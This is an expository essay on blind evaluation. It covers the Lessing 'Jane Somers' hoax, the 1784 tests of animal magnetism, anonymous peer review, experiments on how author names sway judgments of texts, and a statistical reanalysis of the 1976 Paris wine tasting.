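# Blind evaluation: judging work and arguments without knowing their source

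## What is blind evaluation, and what is it for?

Blind evaluation means judging something without knowing who made it. Examiners mark scripts that carry a candidate's number instead of a name. Wine tasters drink from covered bottles, orchestras audition players behind a screen, and scientific journals remove authors' names from manuscripts before referees read them. The aim in each case is to keep judges' attention on the work, so that the maker's reputation, sex or nationality doesn't sway them.

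In 1982 Doris Lessing, the author of *The Golden Notebook* and later a Nobel laureate, sent *The Diary of a Good Neighbour* to three London publishers as the first novel of an unknown writer called Jane Somers. She later explained that she had wanted to show how much more respect a known author gets than an unknown one. Granada and Jonathan Cape, Lessing's own publisher, turned it down. Cape called one of the Somers novels "not commercially viable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doris Lessing remembered* (2013). Michael Joseph published the book in 1983, to mild reviews and moderate sales. In 1984, after a second Somers novel, the public learned who had written them. Michael Joseph reissued both books in one volume under Lessing's name, and Ian Hamilton reported in the London Review of Books that they began to sell well, though he attributed this to the hoax.

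The affair became a cautionary tale for publishers and a lasting embarrassment to James Lasdun, the young reader at Cape who had turned the book down. Bookforum relates that he avoided Lessing's writing for decades afterwards. He may have been too hard on himself, since Hamilton, who read both novels knowing who had written them, thought them poor and was surprised that Somers hadn't been treated more harshly. Accounts also differ on the number of refusals. Hamilton counted two, while MacErlean counted ten in *Alias Doris*, a review of the reissue. More importantly, the National Library of Scotland's *Doris Lessing's pen name 'Jane Somers'* adds that the British and American publishers who accepted the books had known from the beginning that Lessing wrote them, so only the publishers who refused the manuscript had judged it blind.

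The book would almost certainly have sold better under Lessing's name. MacErlean put the hardback sales of the first Somers novel at 2,000 copies and reckoned that anything by Lessing might sell half a million. But whether knowing her name would have made the publishers' judgment better or worse depends on how good the novel is, which the hoax could not establish.

### The vocabulary

A *source label* is whatever a judge is told, true or false, about who or what produced a work or argument. Blind evaluation removes the label. An experimenter can also keep the work or argument the same and change the label, which is roughly what Lessing did with the name "Jane Somers".

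*No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024), a philosophical defence of blind review, defines blinding more generally as keeping irrelevant information from a judge. Information is irrelevant when it is not good evidence for answering the question the judge has been given, so the same fact can be irrelevant at one stage and relevant at the next. A reviewer may be better able to judge whether a study's methods are sound without seeing the results, but then needs the results to judge whether the conclusions follow. Someone still has to decide whether an author's name is evidence of anything, and people in different fields decide that differently.

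Journals have their own terms, which they took over from clinical trials in the 1980s. Pontille and Torny (2015), in *From Manuscript Evaluation to Article Valuation*, a history of refereeing, sort the options by whose names stay hidden:

| | Author does not know the reviewer | Author knows the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer does not know the author** | Double-blind review | "Blind review" |
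| **Reviewer knows the author** | Single-blind review | Open review |

The terms can be somewhat misleading. In single-blind review, the reviewer's identity is hidden from the author, but the reviewer still sees the author's name. Some journals go further than double-blind review and hide the author's identity from the editor too. The philosophy journal *Ergo* does this, and its editors ask any referee who recognises the author to decline without saying why, noting that the referee might even be the author.

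Removing the author's name from a work doesn't always hide who made it. *Identity leakage* means clues in the work itself that let a judge guess the maker, such as a habit of style, an unusual piece of equipment, or repeated citations to the author's own papers. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies across disciplines in which attempts to hide authors from referees succeeded between 53 and 79 per cent of the time. Pontille and Torny recount that editors in the experimental sciences argued in the 1960s that referees who cannot see a name will guess one and judge by it, whether or not the guess is right.

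The novel Lessing wrote as Somers gave few clues to its author. Some reviewers had complained that Lessing no longer wrote realistic fiction, yet none of them recognised her when the book reached them. She later conceded that as Somers she had written in ways she could not as Lessing, which makes their failure more understandable.

### From mesmerism to manuscripts

*A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) traces blind tests back to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. Later experimenters copied an example from 1784. Anton Mesmer had drawn crowds in Paris by treating illness with "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid that he claimed to direct through the body. He let people examine his results but never his methods. But Deslon, a Paris physician who practised the same treatment, cooperated with a commission appointed by Louis XVI,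 whose members included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

The commissioners whose papers are translated in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism* (Donaldson, 2014) declined to count cures, because sick people often recover on their own and magnetism would get the credit. They had watched patients cough, weep and fall into convulsions (a "crisis", in the magnetisers' language) and did not think that everyone was faking. They wanted to know whether the magnetic fluid or the patients' expectation of it caused these reactions. To separate the two, they led people to believe they were being magnetised when they were not, and magnetised people without their knowledge.

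One woman felt heat where the magnetiser pointed while she could see him, but once the commissioners covered her eyes, she felt it in other places. In another test, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden at Passy and brought a boy of about twelve whom he had picked as sensitive, so that nobody could blame a failure on the subject. The commissioners kept the boy under watch in the house, blindfolded him, and stood between him and Deslon to block any signal. They led him to four trees, none of them the apricot. He sweated and coughed at the first and grew more confused as he went on. At the fourth, forty-eight feet from the magnetised tree, he lost consciousness and his limbs went rigid. Deslon objected that all trees are naturally somewhat magnetic. The commissioners replied that, if so, no sensitive person could safely walk into a garden.

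For the converse test they used a linen worker who had earlier gone into crisis within three minutes merely because she believed someone was magnetising her. They seated her in a doorway with a paper screen behind her, and one of them magnetised her from the other side for half an hour, following all the rules of the practice. She chatted cheerfully throughout and said she felt well.

The commissioners in 1784 blindfolded patients rather than people judging a piece of work, but the same design applies to blind evaluation. The patients' belief that a magnetiser was treating them served as the source label, and the commissioners varied that belief separately from the treatment.

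Doctors were slow to adopt blind evaluation, and at first they used it mostly against outsiders. Kaptchuk describes how orthodox doctors used blind tests to expose healers they distrusted, and how those healers adopted the same tests to vindicate themselves. In one of the most sophisticated early trials, in Milwaukee in 1879–80, neither patients nor experimenters knew who was getting a homeopathic remedy and who was getting a sugar pill. Doctors were less eager to test their own remedies this way. Blind assessment remained marginal in medical research until random assignment of patients became accepted in the second half of the twentieth century.

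Journals have kept reviewers anonymous for so long that the origin of the practice is unknown. Madden (2000), in *When did peer review become anonymous?*, asked several long-established journals when they had adopted it, and none of his correspondents knew. Hiding authors' identities from reviewers is easier to date. In June 1955 the *American Sociological Review* told contributors that, "as an experiment", its assistant editors would judge papers without seeing names or institutions. According to Pontille and Torny, the American Sociological Association extended the rule to all its journals in 1967, and it spread through the social sciences and humanities in the mid-1970s. Research on reviewer bias encouraged this spread, as did groups of women in the American learned societies, who pointed to the low acceptance rates of articles by female scholars. Most editors in physics, medicine and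 biology rejected the same proposal because they thought reviewers needed to know whose laboratory a result came from to judge how far to believe it.

### Four things that blinding might be for

The women who campaigned in the 1970s wanted *equal treatment of makers*, meaning that a manuscript should get the same reception whoever wrote it. An editor may care more about *accurate judgment*, meaning picking the better papers. Ballantyne and Celniker distinguish these easily confused aims, pointing out that an impartial reviewer can still praise a flawed study or miss a good one. An editor who accepted papers by drawing lots would treat every author alike but choose no better than chance.

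At a conference on judgment and decision-making, reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors and marked down Asian authors, while reviewers who did not see names showed neither bias. The ratings made with names visible were no better at predicting how good the submissions would turn out to be. Hiding the names made the treatment fairer with no evident loss of accuracy, though it may not have led to better choices.

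Ballantyne and Celniker think impartiality helps accuracy in the long run because it removes one source of error. They allow for exceptions in principle, since an author's record could be a better guide than a mediocre reviewer's opinion, but they doubt that reviewers can recognize these cases.

Blinding can also serve *visible impartiality*. Ballantyne and Celniker expect outsiders to trust a field more if they know it hides authors' names. Their evidence is indirect, showing that people trust an institution less when they think it biased, even if the bias favours them. It is a reasonable guess, but blinding can make a field look fair without making it fairer. In a small field where every referee recognises every author, a journal can gain public trust by removing all the names, yet still accept the same papers as before.

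The commissioners of 1784 had another purpose, to find out what people respond to. That requires a comparison as well as a blindfold. A journal that hides every author's name from every referee may prevent bias very effectively, but to learn how much bias it prevented, it would have to show some referees the real names or false ones.

### Agreement is easier to measure than correctness

Accuracy is the hardest of the four aims to check, and three terms help explain why. *Reliability* is how far judges agree with each other, or with themselves on a second try. *Validity* is how far a judgment tracks the quality the judge is trying to measure. *Ground truth* is an independent answer to check the judgment against. Deslon's sensitive patients were fairly reliable, in that they repeatedly went into crisis when they expected to. They had no validity as detectors of magnetism, and the commissioners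 could prove this because they had a ground truth, since they knew which tree Deslon had treated.

Publishers' readers and judges of music or moral arguments have nothing like the apricot tree to go by. Reliability is still easy to measure in such fields by giving two people the same item and seeing whether they agree. Measuring validity would require already having the right answer. Researchers use stand-ins such as expert ratings, sales, attendance at a talk or later publication, but these are judgments too, often made by people who knew whose work it was. For example, a famous speaker can draw a large audience regardless of the talk's quality.

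Hiding the maker's name can make judges agree less even as their scores become more accurate, so agreement is not a reliable sign of correctness. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the quality of the work, with a variance of 4; the effect of the maker's name, which is the same for all judges and also has a variance of 4; and the judge's private noise, with a variance of 8. The total variance is 16. Two judges' scores share the quality and name parts, so they correlate at (4 + 4)/16 = 0.50. Each judge's score correlates with true quality at √(4/16), which is also 0.50. Hiding the name reduces the total variance to 12, lowers the correlation between judges to 4/12, or about 0.33, and raises each judge's correlation with quality to √(4/12), or about 0.58.

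These blind judges agree with each other less, but their judgments are closer to the truth. An observer who didn't know the work's true quality would see only the fall in agreement, and might well conclude that hiding the names had made the judging worse. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the name having no connection with quality. When good makers tend to have good reputations, hiding the names improves validity less and can even reduce it.

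Readers can assess a blind evaluation by asking what exactly the judges did not know, whether they found out, and what the result was compared with. The tree experiment does well on all three questions. The boy did not know which tree Deslon had treated, the commissioners guarded against signals, and they could compare where he had his crisis with where the treated apricot tree stood. Lessing's hoax does much worse. Her name seems to have stayed hidden from Cape and Granada, but the publishers who accepted the book knew she had written it. She also never sent the same manuscript to similar publishers as a new novel by Doris Lessing, so there was no comparison.

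## How much does a name change what people think of a text?

In the 1930s psychologists began to make the kind of comparison in the laboratory that Lessing's hoax lacked. They put different names under the same passage, or under passages of equal merit, and recorded how the ratings changed. They used the term *prestige suggestion* for a change in someone's judgment of a text caused by the name attached to it.

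### Sixteen passages by one author

In 1935 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif described three experiments on literary taste in *An Experimental Study of Stereotypes*. He first asked students at Harvard and at Radcliffe, its sister college for women, to rank sixteen authors, including Dickens, Tolstoy, Poe and Mark Twain, by how much they liked their work. A month later he asked the same students to rank sixteen descriptive passages of three or four lines, each with one of the sixteen names below it. Robert Louis Stevenson had actually written all the passages, and three judges had found them about equal in merit. No student suspected the trick.

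For each student, Sherif calculated the correlation between their ranking of the authors and their ranking of the passages attributed to those authors. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and a correlation near 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was 0.45 for 25 Harvard students and 0.53 for 11 Radcliffe students. Squaring 0.45 gives about 0.2, so liking for the supposed author accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in how the Harvard group ranked the passages.

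Those averages leave out 16 of the 52 students, who said afterwards that they had made a special effort to cover or disregard the names. Their correlations averaged −0.03 at Harvard and 0.04 at Radcliffe. These students may have cared less about authors to begin with, since Sherif sorted them by their own reports and did not assign anyone to ignore the names. The result therefore doesn't establish that people can ignore a name if they try.

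Another weakness was that each passage carried the same name for every student, so the passages under popular names might by chance have been the better ones. Sherif dealt with this the following year in Ankara, using Turkish authors and twelve passages by a single writer. He gave each half of the students a different version, with the names in a different order. The average correlation for 106 students was 0.47, and the two versions gave much the same result. He then repeated the Harvard experiment with two versions of the Stevenson passages. The correlation was lower, at 0.36 for 57 people, while nine others who had ignored the names averaged 0.03.

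So the effect held up across two countries and two literatures. Its size is harder to interpret, because Sherif's design made it easy for the names to affect the rankings. He chose very short passages that differed little in quality, and told students to guess if they could not tell which they preferred. A student with no real preference among sixteen short passages by Stevenson had little besides the names to go on. Rankings also don't show how strongly students felt, since a slight preference and a strong one produce the same order. Several students noticed that the names were influencing them and resented it, writing that they wished the names had not been there.

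### Jefferson's rebellion and Lenin's

Irving Lorge applied the method to political statements in 1936. He had people rate their agreement with each statement, then rate it again under a different name. He also asked how much they respected the public figures he named. Agreement tended to rise or fall with people's opinion of the supposed author. His most famous item was the remark that "a little rebellion now and then is a good thing", which Thomas Jefferson wrote in a letter of 1787. Readers liked it better when it was attributed to Jefferson than when it was attributed to Lenin.

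Lorge assumed that the statement had stayed the same and only the readers' opinion of it had changed. Solomon Asch denied this in 1948. He argued that readers rate what they take the words to say, and a sentence like Jefferson's doesn't specify who is rebelling, against what, or whether the rebellion is violent. Readers fill in these details from what they know of the author and his times, so when an experimenter replaces Jefferson's name with Lenin's, they are judging a different claim. Someone who agrees with Jefferson's remark and disagrees with Lenin's has not been inconsistent and need not have deferred to anybody, because the same standards can give different answers for different claims.

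Asch supported this by asking students what the sentence meant, showing some of them Jefferson's name and others Lenin's. Students who saw Jefferson's name tended to take "rebellion" to mean something mild, such as political agitation or openness to new ideas in government, while those who saw Lenin's took it to mean revolution and the violence that goes with it. Asch found the same effect with a passage declaring that the old unrestrained capitalism was gone for good. Readers who thought Eric Johnston of the US Chamber of Commerce had written it saw an enlightened businessman's view of where business should go, while those who attributed it to the union leader Harry Bridges saw a record of what labour had won and meant to keep.

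These answers are good evidence that a name changes how people understand an ambiguous text, but weaker evidence that the new understanding causes the change in agreement. A student who dislikes Lenin may reject the sentence at once and then, when asked what it means, give it a violent interpretation that justifies the rejection. Asking the question may also make readers think harder about the author.

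Asch still doubted this whole line of research in 1955. In *Opinion and social pressure*, he wondered whether the investigators had been the suggestible ones, and whether their subjects had only given the answers they thought good subjects should give. He also questioned whether people normally change their judgment of something without first changing what they know or assume about it. An article in The Psychologist traces his interest in conformity to these early studies, in which people moved towards an authority or a majority that had offered no arguments. Their behaviour would be less puzzling if they had reinterpreted what they were judging, since a name can carry information even without an argument.

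Sherif's view was closer to this than the dispute might suggest. He had written that the same statement from two different people arouses "quite different experiences" in a reader, which is close to saying that the reader meets two different statements. But the passages he used were descriptive prose and made no political claim, so it is less clear what readers could have reinterpreted, though perhaps a few lines about a dark house seem more sinister to readers who think Poe wrote them.

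An experimenter could separate reinterpretation from deference by fixing the meaning of the text. Suppose a second sentence stated that "rebellion" in Jefferson's sentence means an armed rising against an elected government. Readers would then have much less room to imagine a gentler or bloodier version. If they agreed equally under Jefferson's name and Lenin's, that would favour Asch's explanation, reinterpretation. If they still agreed more under Jefferson's name, they would be deferring to him.

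Another test would be to have readers paraphrase the text under each name, then ask new readers to rate the paraphrases with the names removed. If the new readers preferred the Jefferson paraphrases about as strongly as the original readers preferred the text under Jefferson's name, the difference in meaning would be large enough to explain the original effect. This test is less decisive, because readers who first deferred to the name and then rationalised their judgement would also have written different paraphrases.

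If readers merely defer to names, blind evaluation removes a distortion without changing what the claim means. If Asch was right, it also makes the claim vaguer, and each reader has to guess at the missing context.

### Economists under the wrong names

Economists are an interesting test case because many of them consider economics the most scientific of the social sciences. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with doctorates, to rate their agreement with fifteen statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements covered topics such as inequality, intellectual property and the methods of economics. Most came from prominent mainstream economists, roughly those working in the neoclassical tradition that dominates university departments. Javdani and Chang chose obscure statements so that few people would recognise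 the real author.

For each statement, an economist was randomly shown the name of either a mainstream figure or a less mainstream one. Each name came with the person's affiliation and the title of a publication, such as *Rethinking Marxism*, chosen to make the person's leanings clear. A separate group saw all fifteen statements without names.

Average agreement was 3.6 under the mainstream names. It fell by 0.26 points when the name was less mainstream and by 0.41 points when there was no name. These drops equal 22 and 35 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The smaller drop is equivalent to about one economist in four moving one step down the scale, say from "agree" to "neutral", while the rest did not move. Most opinions about these statements evidently did not depend on the name. But the effect was fairly consistent, since a less mainstream name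 lowered agreement with twelve of the fifteen statements and removing the name lowered agreement with all fifteen.

Javdani and Chang afterwards asked the economists how one should evaluate a claim, and 82 per cent said by its substance alone. The researchers concluded that economists have an ideological bias against less mainstream sources and an "authority bias" in favour of eminent ones.

Economists agreed least with statements when they saw no name, so a less mainstream name seems on average to have raised agreement, by about 0.15 points compared with blind reading, though a mainstream name raised it more. Macroeconomists were an exception. Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered their agreement by a third of a standard deviation, while removing the name lowered it by only a fifth, so they agreed less with a statement under a less mainstream name than under no name.

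Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names, because the group without names also received different instructions. Javdani and Chang told that group that all the statements came from scholars in economics, and that the names were missing so that people would evaluate only the content. That notice may itself have made readers more critical. Giving the notice to everyone, or to no one, would have been a better control.

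Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Economists who saw a trusted name might have skimmed the statement and agreed out of politeness or haste, but they spent as long on the survey as those who saw a mixture of less mainstream names, which suggests that both groups read with equal care. Widespread suspicion about the attributions also seems unlikely. Fewer than a dozen people wrote in to report a wrong attribution, nearly all about the same statement, and they assumed it was a mistake.

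*Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) reports a companion experiment on 2,735 economics students in ten countries. Attributing a statement to a less mainstream source lowered agreement by 16 per cent of a standard deviation, somewhat less than among the economists. Removing the name lowered agreement by 35 per cent of a standard deviation, the same as among the economists. One of the statements was a complaint by the economist Dani Rodrik that the profession's socialisation pushes its members to think alike. Three-quarters of the students agreed with it, but agreement fell when it was attributed to Anwar Shaikh, an economist well outside the mainstream. The same two researchers collected both sets of data in the same months of 2017 and 2018, so the student results extend the finding to a new group but are not an independent replication.

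In the two experiments, changing the name had a larger effect on men than on women, among both economists and students. The drop was 24 per cent of a standard deviation for male economists and 14 per cent for female ones. This also contradicts Sherif, who found slightly higher correlations among women and thought they might be more open to the influence of names. But his groups were small, and liking a novelist is quite different from trusting an economist, so there may be no general rule about which sex is more influenced.

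### Ambiguity, knowledge and politics

Sherif expected names to matter most when readers have little in the text to judge by, and Asch's account implies the same for texts with several possible meanings. Javdani and Chang chose dense, many-sided statements because they expected these to leave more room for bias. All of these experimenters therefore used material on which a name should have a large effect. None of them compared clear texts with ambiguous ones, so the role of ambiguity is plausible but untested in these experiments. A Nobel laureate's name can sway even referees who have a whole manuscript in front of them, so length and detail don't fully protect against bias.

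The contrast between the names matters too, though not always as expected. Economists agreed with three of the fifteen statements as much under the less mainstream name as under the mainstream one. The pairs were Rodrik and Paul Krugman, Irving Fisher and John Kenneth Galbraith, and Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud. Javdani and Chang suggest that the ideological distance within these pairs was too small to provoke a reaction. That explanation is reasonable for Rodrik and Krugman but hard to accept for Hayek, a champion of free markets, and Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. Economists may trust Freud on some subjects, or the content of that statement may have left little room for a name to change their opinion.

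The evidence that people rely less on names when they know the subject is poor. *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019), an earlier version of the economists' study, reports that changing or removing the names had similar effects on experts in the relevant area and on other economists. It also reports that neither change affected economists' confidence in their answers, although they agreed less with a statement under a different name.

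Changing the name had a larger effect on students with more training, lowering agreement by 23 per cent of a standard deviation among doctoral students, against about 9 per cent among undergraduates and master's students. Javdani and Chang propose that long exposure to mainstream economics strengthens the bias, or that students who dislike the mainstream drop out before reaching a doctorate. A simpler possibility is that doctoral students know more of the names. An undergraduate who has never heard of either author has less reason to react when one replaces the other, even with a book title as a hint. Students learn reputations as they learn a field, and this could cancel any independence their knowledge gives them.

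Personal experience may work differently from expertise. One statement said that economics had made little progress in closing its gender gap and that the obstacles facing women were real. Women agreed with it equally whether it was attributed to Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream economist, or Diane Elson, a left-leaning economist and sociologist. Men agreed less than women overall, and less still when it was attributed to Elson. Javdani and Chang suggest that women set ideology aside on a matter that concerned them personally. The result fits equally well with women already having an opinion and not needing a name to guide them. Both explanations rest on only one of the fifteen statements.

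The reader's politics made a clearer difference. The less mainstream authors were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones, and Javdani and Chang compared economists by where they placed themselves on the political spectrum. The figures below are fractions of a standard deviation. The last column is the effect of changing the name minus the effect of removing it, which gives the effect of a less mainstream name compared with no name.

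| Economist's politics | Mainstream name changed to a less mainstream one | Mainstream name removed | Less mainstream name compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 | +0.10 |
| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 | +0.12 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 | +0.03 |

Names influenced economists on the far left too, even though replacing one name with another hardly changed their agreement. When the names were removed, their agreement fell as much as other people's. They seem to have given credit to both mainstream and non-mainstream authors, while economists on the right gave it only to mainstream ones. Those on the right were also more likely to say that only the content of a claim should count.

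Javdani and Chang used this pattern to answer an obvious defence of the economists, that a reader who is unsure about a claim can sensibly treat the author's expertise as a reason to believe it. They argued that if mainstream authors were simply more credible, changing the name should have lowered agreement by the same amount whatever the reader's politics. Because the effect varied with politics, they concluded that the economists were biased.

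The argument rules out the idea that everyone was responding to a credibility that all economists recognise, but it does not quite establish bias. An economist who has concluded, after long study, that Marxists are usually wrong about markets is being consistent in giving less weight to a Marxist's claim about markets. The experiment does not test whether the earlier conclusion was fair.

The economists' politics affected their agreement more than the names did. When the statements carried mainstream names, economists on the far right agreed with them about 0.6 of a standard deviation less than those on the far left, nearly three times the average effect of changing the name.

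Asch's explanation could still account for these results, because Javdani and Chang asked the economists how much they agreed with each statement and how confident they were, but not what they took it to mean. The largest drop in agreement came on the statement most critical of mainstream economics and its methods. Economists may read such criticism as a call for reform when it comes from an insider but as a call to abandon the mainstream approach when it comes from a known opponent, and they might well support only the first.

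## Who won the 1976 Paris wine tasting?

Californian wines came first among both the reds and the whites at the Paris tasting of 24 May 1976, by the count of Steven Spurrier, the British wine merchant who ran it. Spurrier hid the labels from nine French experts and asked them to score the Californian wines alongside some of the most famous wines of Bordeaux and Burgundy. A wine label carries a reputation that affects drinkers, much as an author's name affects readers. George Taber of Time magazine, the only reporter there, called the tasting the "Judgment of Paris", and it became the standard example of what can happen when experts cannot see a label.

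### What Spurrier hid and how he counted

Spurrier sold mostly French wine, and he organised the event with his American colleague Patricia Gallagher to mark the bicentenary of the United States. Jeffreys writes in *The Judgement of Paris 50 years on* that Spurrier did not at first intend to have the wines judged. But he worried that his French guests would give the Californian wines only faint praise, so a week before the event he decided to hide the labels and add some of the best wines in France.

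The judges tasted six Californian chardonnays alongside four white Burgundies, and six Californian cabernets alongside four red Bordeaux. The judges included Odette Kahn, editor of *La Revue du vin de France*, Pierre Tari, owner of the Bordeaux estate Château Giscours, and Christian Vannequé, sommelier of the Tour d'Argent restaurant. Each judge scored each wine out of 20. Spurrier set no criteria, so one judge might have rewarded typical Bordeaux character while another rewarded the wines they most enjoyed.

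The judges did not know which wine was in which glass, but they knew that some were French and some Californian. Malkiel (2024) reports in *Tastings at Tea Time* that one judge dismissed a celebrated French wine as "definitely California. It has no nose", meaning it had no smell. Like a referee who guesses a paper's hidden author, a judge who guesses a wine's origin may still score by it. The serving order may have made this worse. The whites came first, and by Taber's account Spurrier announced their result before the judges tasted the reds. Anyone who wanted to prevent a second Californian win then had a reason to try to identify the Californian reds and score them low.

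To get the official result, Spurrier added up the nine French judges' points. He and Gallagher had also scored the wines, but he left their scores out. The table gives the totals for the reds, along with the sum of each wine's ranks, which matters for the later dispute. (A judge's favourite gets rank 1 and his least favourite rank 10, so a low sum is good. Tied wines share the average of their places.)

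| Red wine | Origin | Points out of 180 | Lowest and highest score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's Leap 1973 | California | 127.5 | 10–16.5 | 32.5 |
| Château Mouton-Rothschild 1970 | Bordeaux | 126 | 11–16 | 36.5 |
| Château Haut-Brion 1970 | Bordeaux | 125.5 | 10–17 | 30 |
| Château Montrose 1970 | Bordeaux | 122 | 11–17 | 32.5 |
| Ridge Monte Bello 1971 | California | 103.5 | 7–17 | 50.5 |
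| Château Léoville Las Cases 1971 | Bordeaux | 97 | 8–12 | 59.5 |
| Mayacamas 1971 | California | 89.5 | 3–14 | 58.5 |
| Clos du Val 1972 | California | 87.5 | 2–16.5 | 63 |
| Heitz Martha's Vineyard 1970 | California | 84 | 2–15 | 64.5 |
| Freemark Abbey 1969 | California | 77 | 5–14 | 67.5 |

Published versions of the score sheet differ by a point or two for some of the lower-ranked wines, but they agree on the top four.

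### A margin of a point and a half

Stag's Leap beat Mouton-Rothschild by 1.5 points out of a possible 180. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero point out in *Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* (2022) that the two wines would have tied if Vannequé had given Stag's Leap 15 instead of 16.5. The individual scores for the four leading wines show how much the result depended on each judge.

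| Judge | Stag's Leap | Mouton-Rothschild | Haut-Brion | Montrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brejoux | 14 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| De Villaine | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Dovaz | 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Kahn | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Dubois-Millot | 16 | 16 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Oliver | 14 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Tari | 13 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Vannequé | 16.5 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| Vrinat | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |

If any one of the nine judges had been absent, Stag's Leap would have kept a clear first place in only four of the nine cases. Mouton-Rothschild would have won without Kahn or without Tari, and Haut-Brion would have won without Dubois-Millot or without Oliver. Without Vannequé, Stag's Leap and Montrose would have tied. Malkiel reports that Kahn was so angry about the result that she asked, unsuccessfully, for her score sheet back. If she had withdrawn it, a French wine would have come first.

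The gap between Stag's Leap and Mouton-Rothschild averages 0.17 points per judge. The judges disagreed so much about the two wines that the standard error of that average is about 0.8 points. The standard error measures how far the average might stray by chance with a different nine judges. If the true gap were 0.17 points, Spurrier would have needed about 850 judges for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

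One solution is to name a single winner only when the scores support one. In *Wine ratings and commercial reality*, De Nicoló (2024) sorts wines into classes so that wines in different classes differ by more than chance would explain. He applies this method to the Paris scores.

### Points or ranks?

Most of the later argument has been about how to combine the scores. In *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically*, first published in 1999, Ashenfelter and Quandt (2018) objected that adding points gives some judges more influence than others. Vannequé's scores for the reds ran from 3 to 17, while Oliver's ran only from 8 to 14, so Vannequé could push two wines more than twice as far apart. Ashenfelter and Quandt therefore converted each judge's points to ranks and added the ranks, counting all eleven tasters, including Spurrier and Gallagher. Stag's Leap still came first, followed by Montrose,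 Mouton-Rothschild and Haut-Brion, but they concluded that only the top two wines and the bottom one stood out statistically from the rest.

Domenic Cicchetti replied in 2004 that converting points into ranks discards information and gives invalid results, and he rejected the conclusion that the Americans had won outright. For example, Vannequé put Ridge half a point below Mouton-Rothschild and Montrose four and a half points below Ridge, but each gap is one place in the ranking.

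Five judges preferred Haut-Brion to Stag's Leap, three preferred Stag's Leap, and de Villaine scored them equally. Stag's Leap still beat Haut-Brion on points because its three supporters scored it higher by a combined 9.5 points, while Haut-Brion's five supporters favored their wine by only 7.5. Montrose also beat Stag's Leap by five judges to three. Ranking Stag's Leap first makes sense if stronger preferences should count for more, but not if the larger gaps only reflect some judges' habit of spreading their scores widely.

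A compromise is to rescale each judge's points to the same average and spread, which evens out the judges' influence but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between each judge's scores. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, recommend normalising scores this way for wine competitions. Normalising the nine French judges' scores leaves Stag's Leap first, ahead of Mouton-Rothschild by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

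In *The Paris 1976 Wine Tastings Revisited Once More*, Cicchetti (2006) asked whether all the judges deserved equal weight. He divided the eleven tasters into five consistent and six inconsistent ones and found that the two groups gave quite different results. He warned against relying only on the combined scores and suggested using consistent tasters to train beginners. But no judge in Paris tasted the same wine twice, so consistency could be measured only by agreement with the other judges. A judge with steady but unusual taste would therefore look inconsistent.

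In 2009, Neal Hulkower found a different winner using the Borda count, a voting method that gives nine points to each judge's favourite wine, eight to the next, and so on down to zero. He prefers it because it uses each judge's full ranking and, he argues, is the only scoring method of its kind that meets the requirements of a rational decision. On the nine official ballots, Haut-Brion comes first with 60 points, followed by Stag's Leap and Montrose with 57.5 each and Mouton-Rothschild with 53.5.

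Hulkower found a different winner because Ashenfelter and Quandt counted two more people, Spurrier and Gallagher. A wine's Borda points are 90 minus its sum of ranks, so the two methods always produce the same order from the same ballots. Spurrier put Haut-Brion last and Gallagher put it ninth, and with their ballots it falls to fourth. Gergaud and colleagues note that Hulkower also found Stag's Leap first when he included all eleven ballots. In the scores used for the tables above, Stag's Leap and Montrose tie when all eleven are counted, so a small difference in the score sheet or in the treatment of ties could decide the winner.

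The Borda count also has a weakness, because a wine's position can depend on which other wines are in the contest. If the nine judges' rankings covered only the four leading wines, Haut-Brion would tie with Montrose for first place and Stag's Leap would come third, even though no judge had changed their mind. Hulkower (2021), in *Contre-degustation Olympiades du Vin According to Borda*, has since applied the method to a tasting held in 1980. He acknowledges that Spurrier asked the judges for points, not rankings, and that nobody knows what they would have done with a different ballot.

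The white wines have a similar problem. The published totals gave Chateau Montelena of California 132 points and the Meursault Charmes from Burgundy 126.5. But Richard Ballantyne, a Master of Wine, noticed in 2026 that the nine judges' individual scores add up to 130.5 for each wine. Using the Borda count, Hulkower found that Montelena came first. Switching from points to ranks therefore means that California loses the reds but wins the whites instead of tying.

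### What can blind tasters tell apart?

The judges could not separate the best wines, but they could tell at least one of the whites from the rest. All nine French judges put the David Bruce chardonnay from California last, with scores from 0 to 8. If they had been scoring at random, the chance of all nine putting the same wine last would be about one in a hundred million.

The judges agreed less about the reds than about the whites. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 when all the judges give the same order. For the nine French judges and the ten reds, it is about 0.31, which is more than chance would produce but low. For all eleven tasters and the whites, it is 0.43. The figure for the whites may be too high, because Raymond Oliver's and Jean-Claude Vrinat's recorded scores for them are identical except for half a point on one wine. The two may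 have conferred, or someone may have copied a sheet wrongly.

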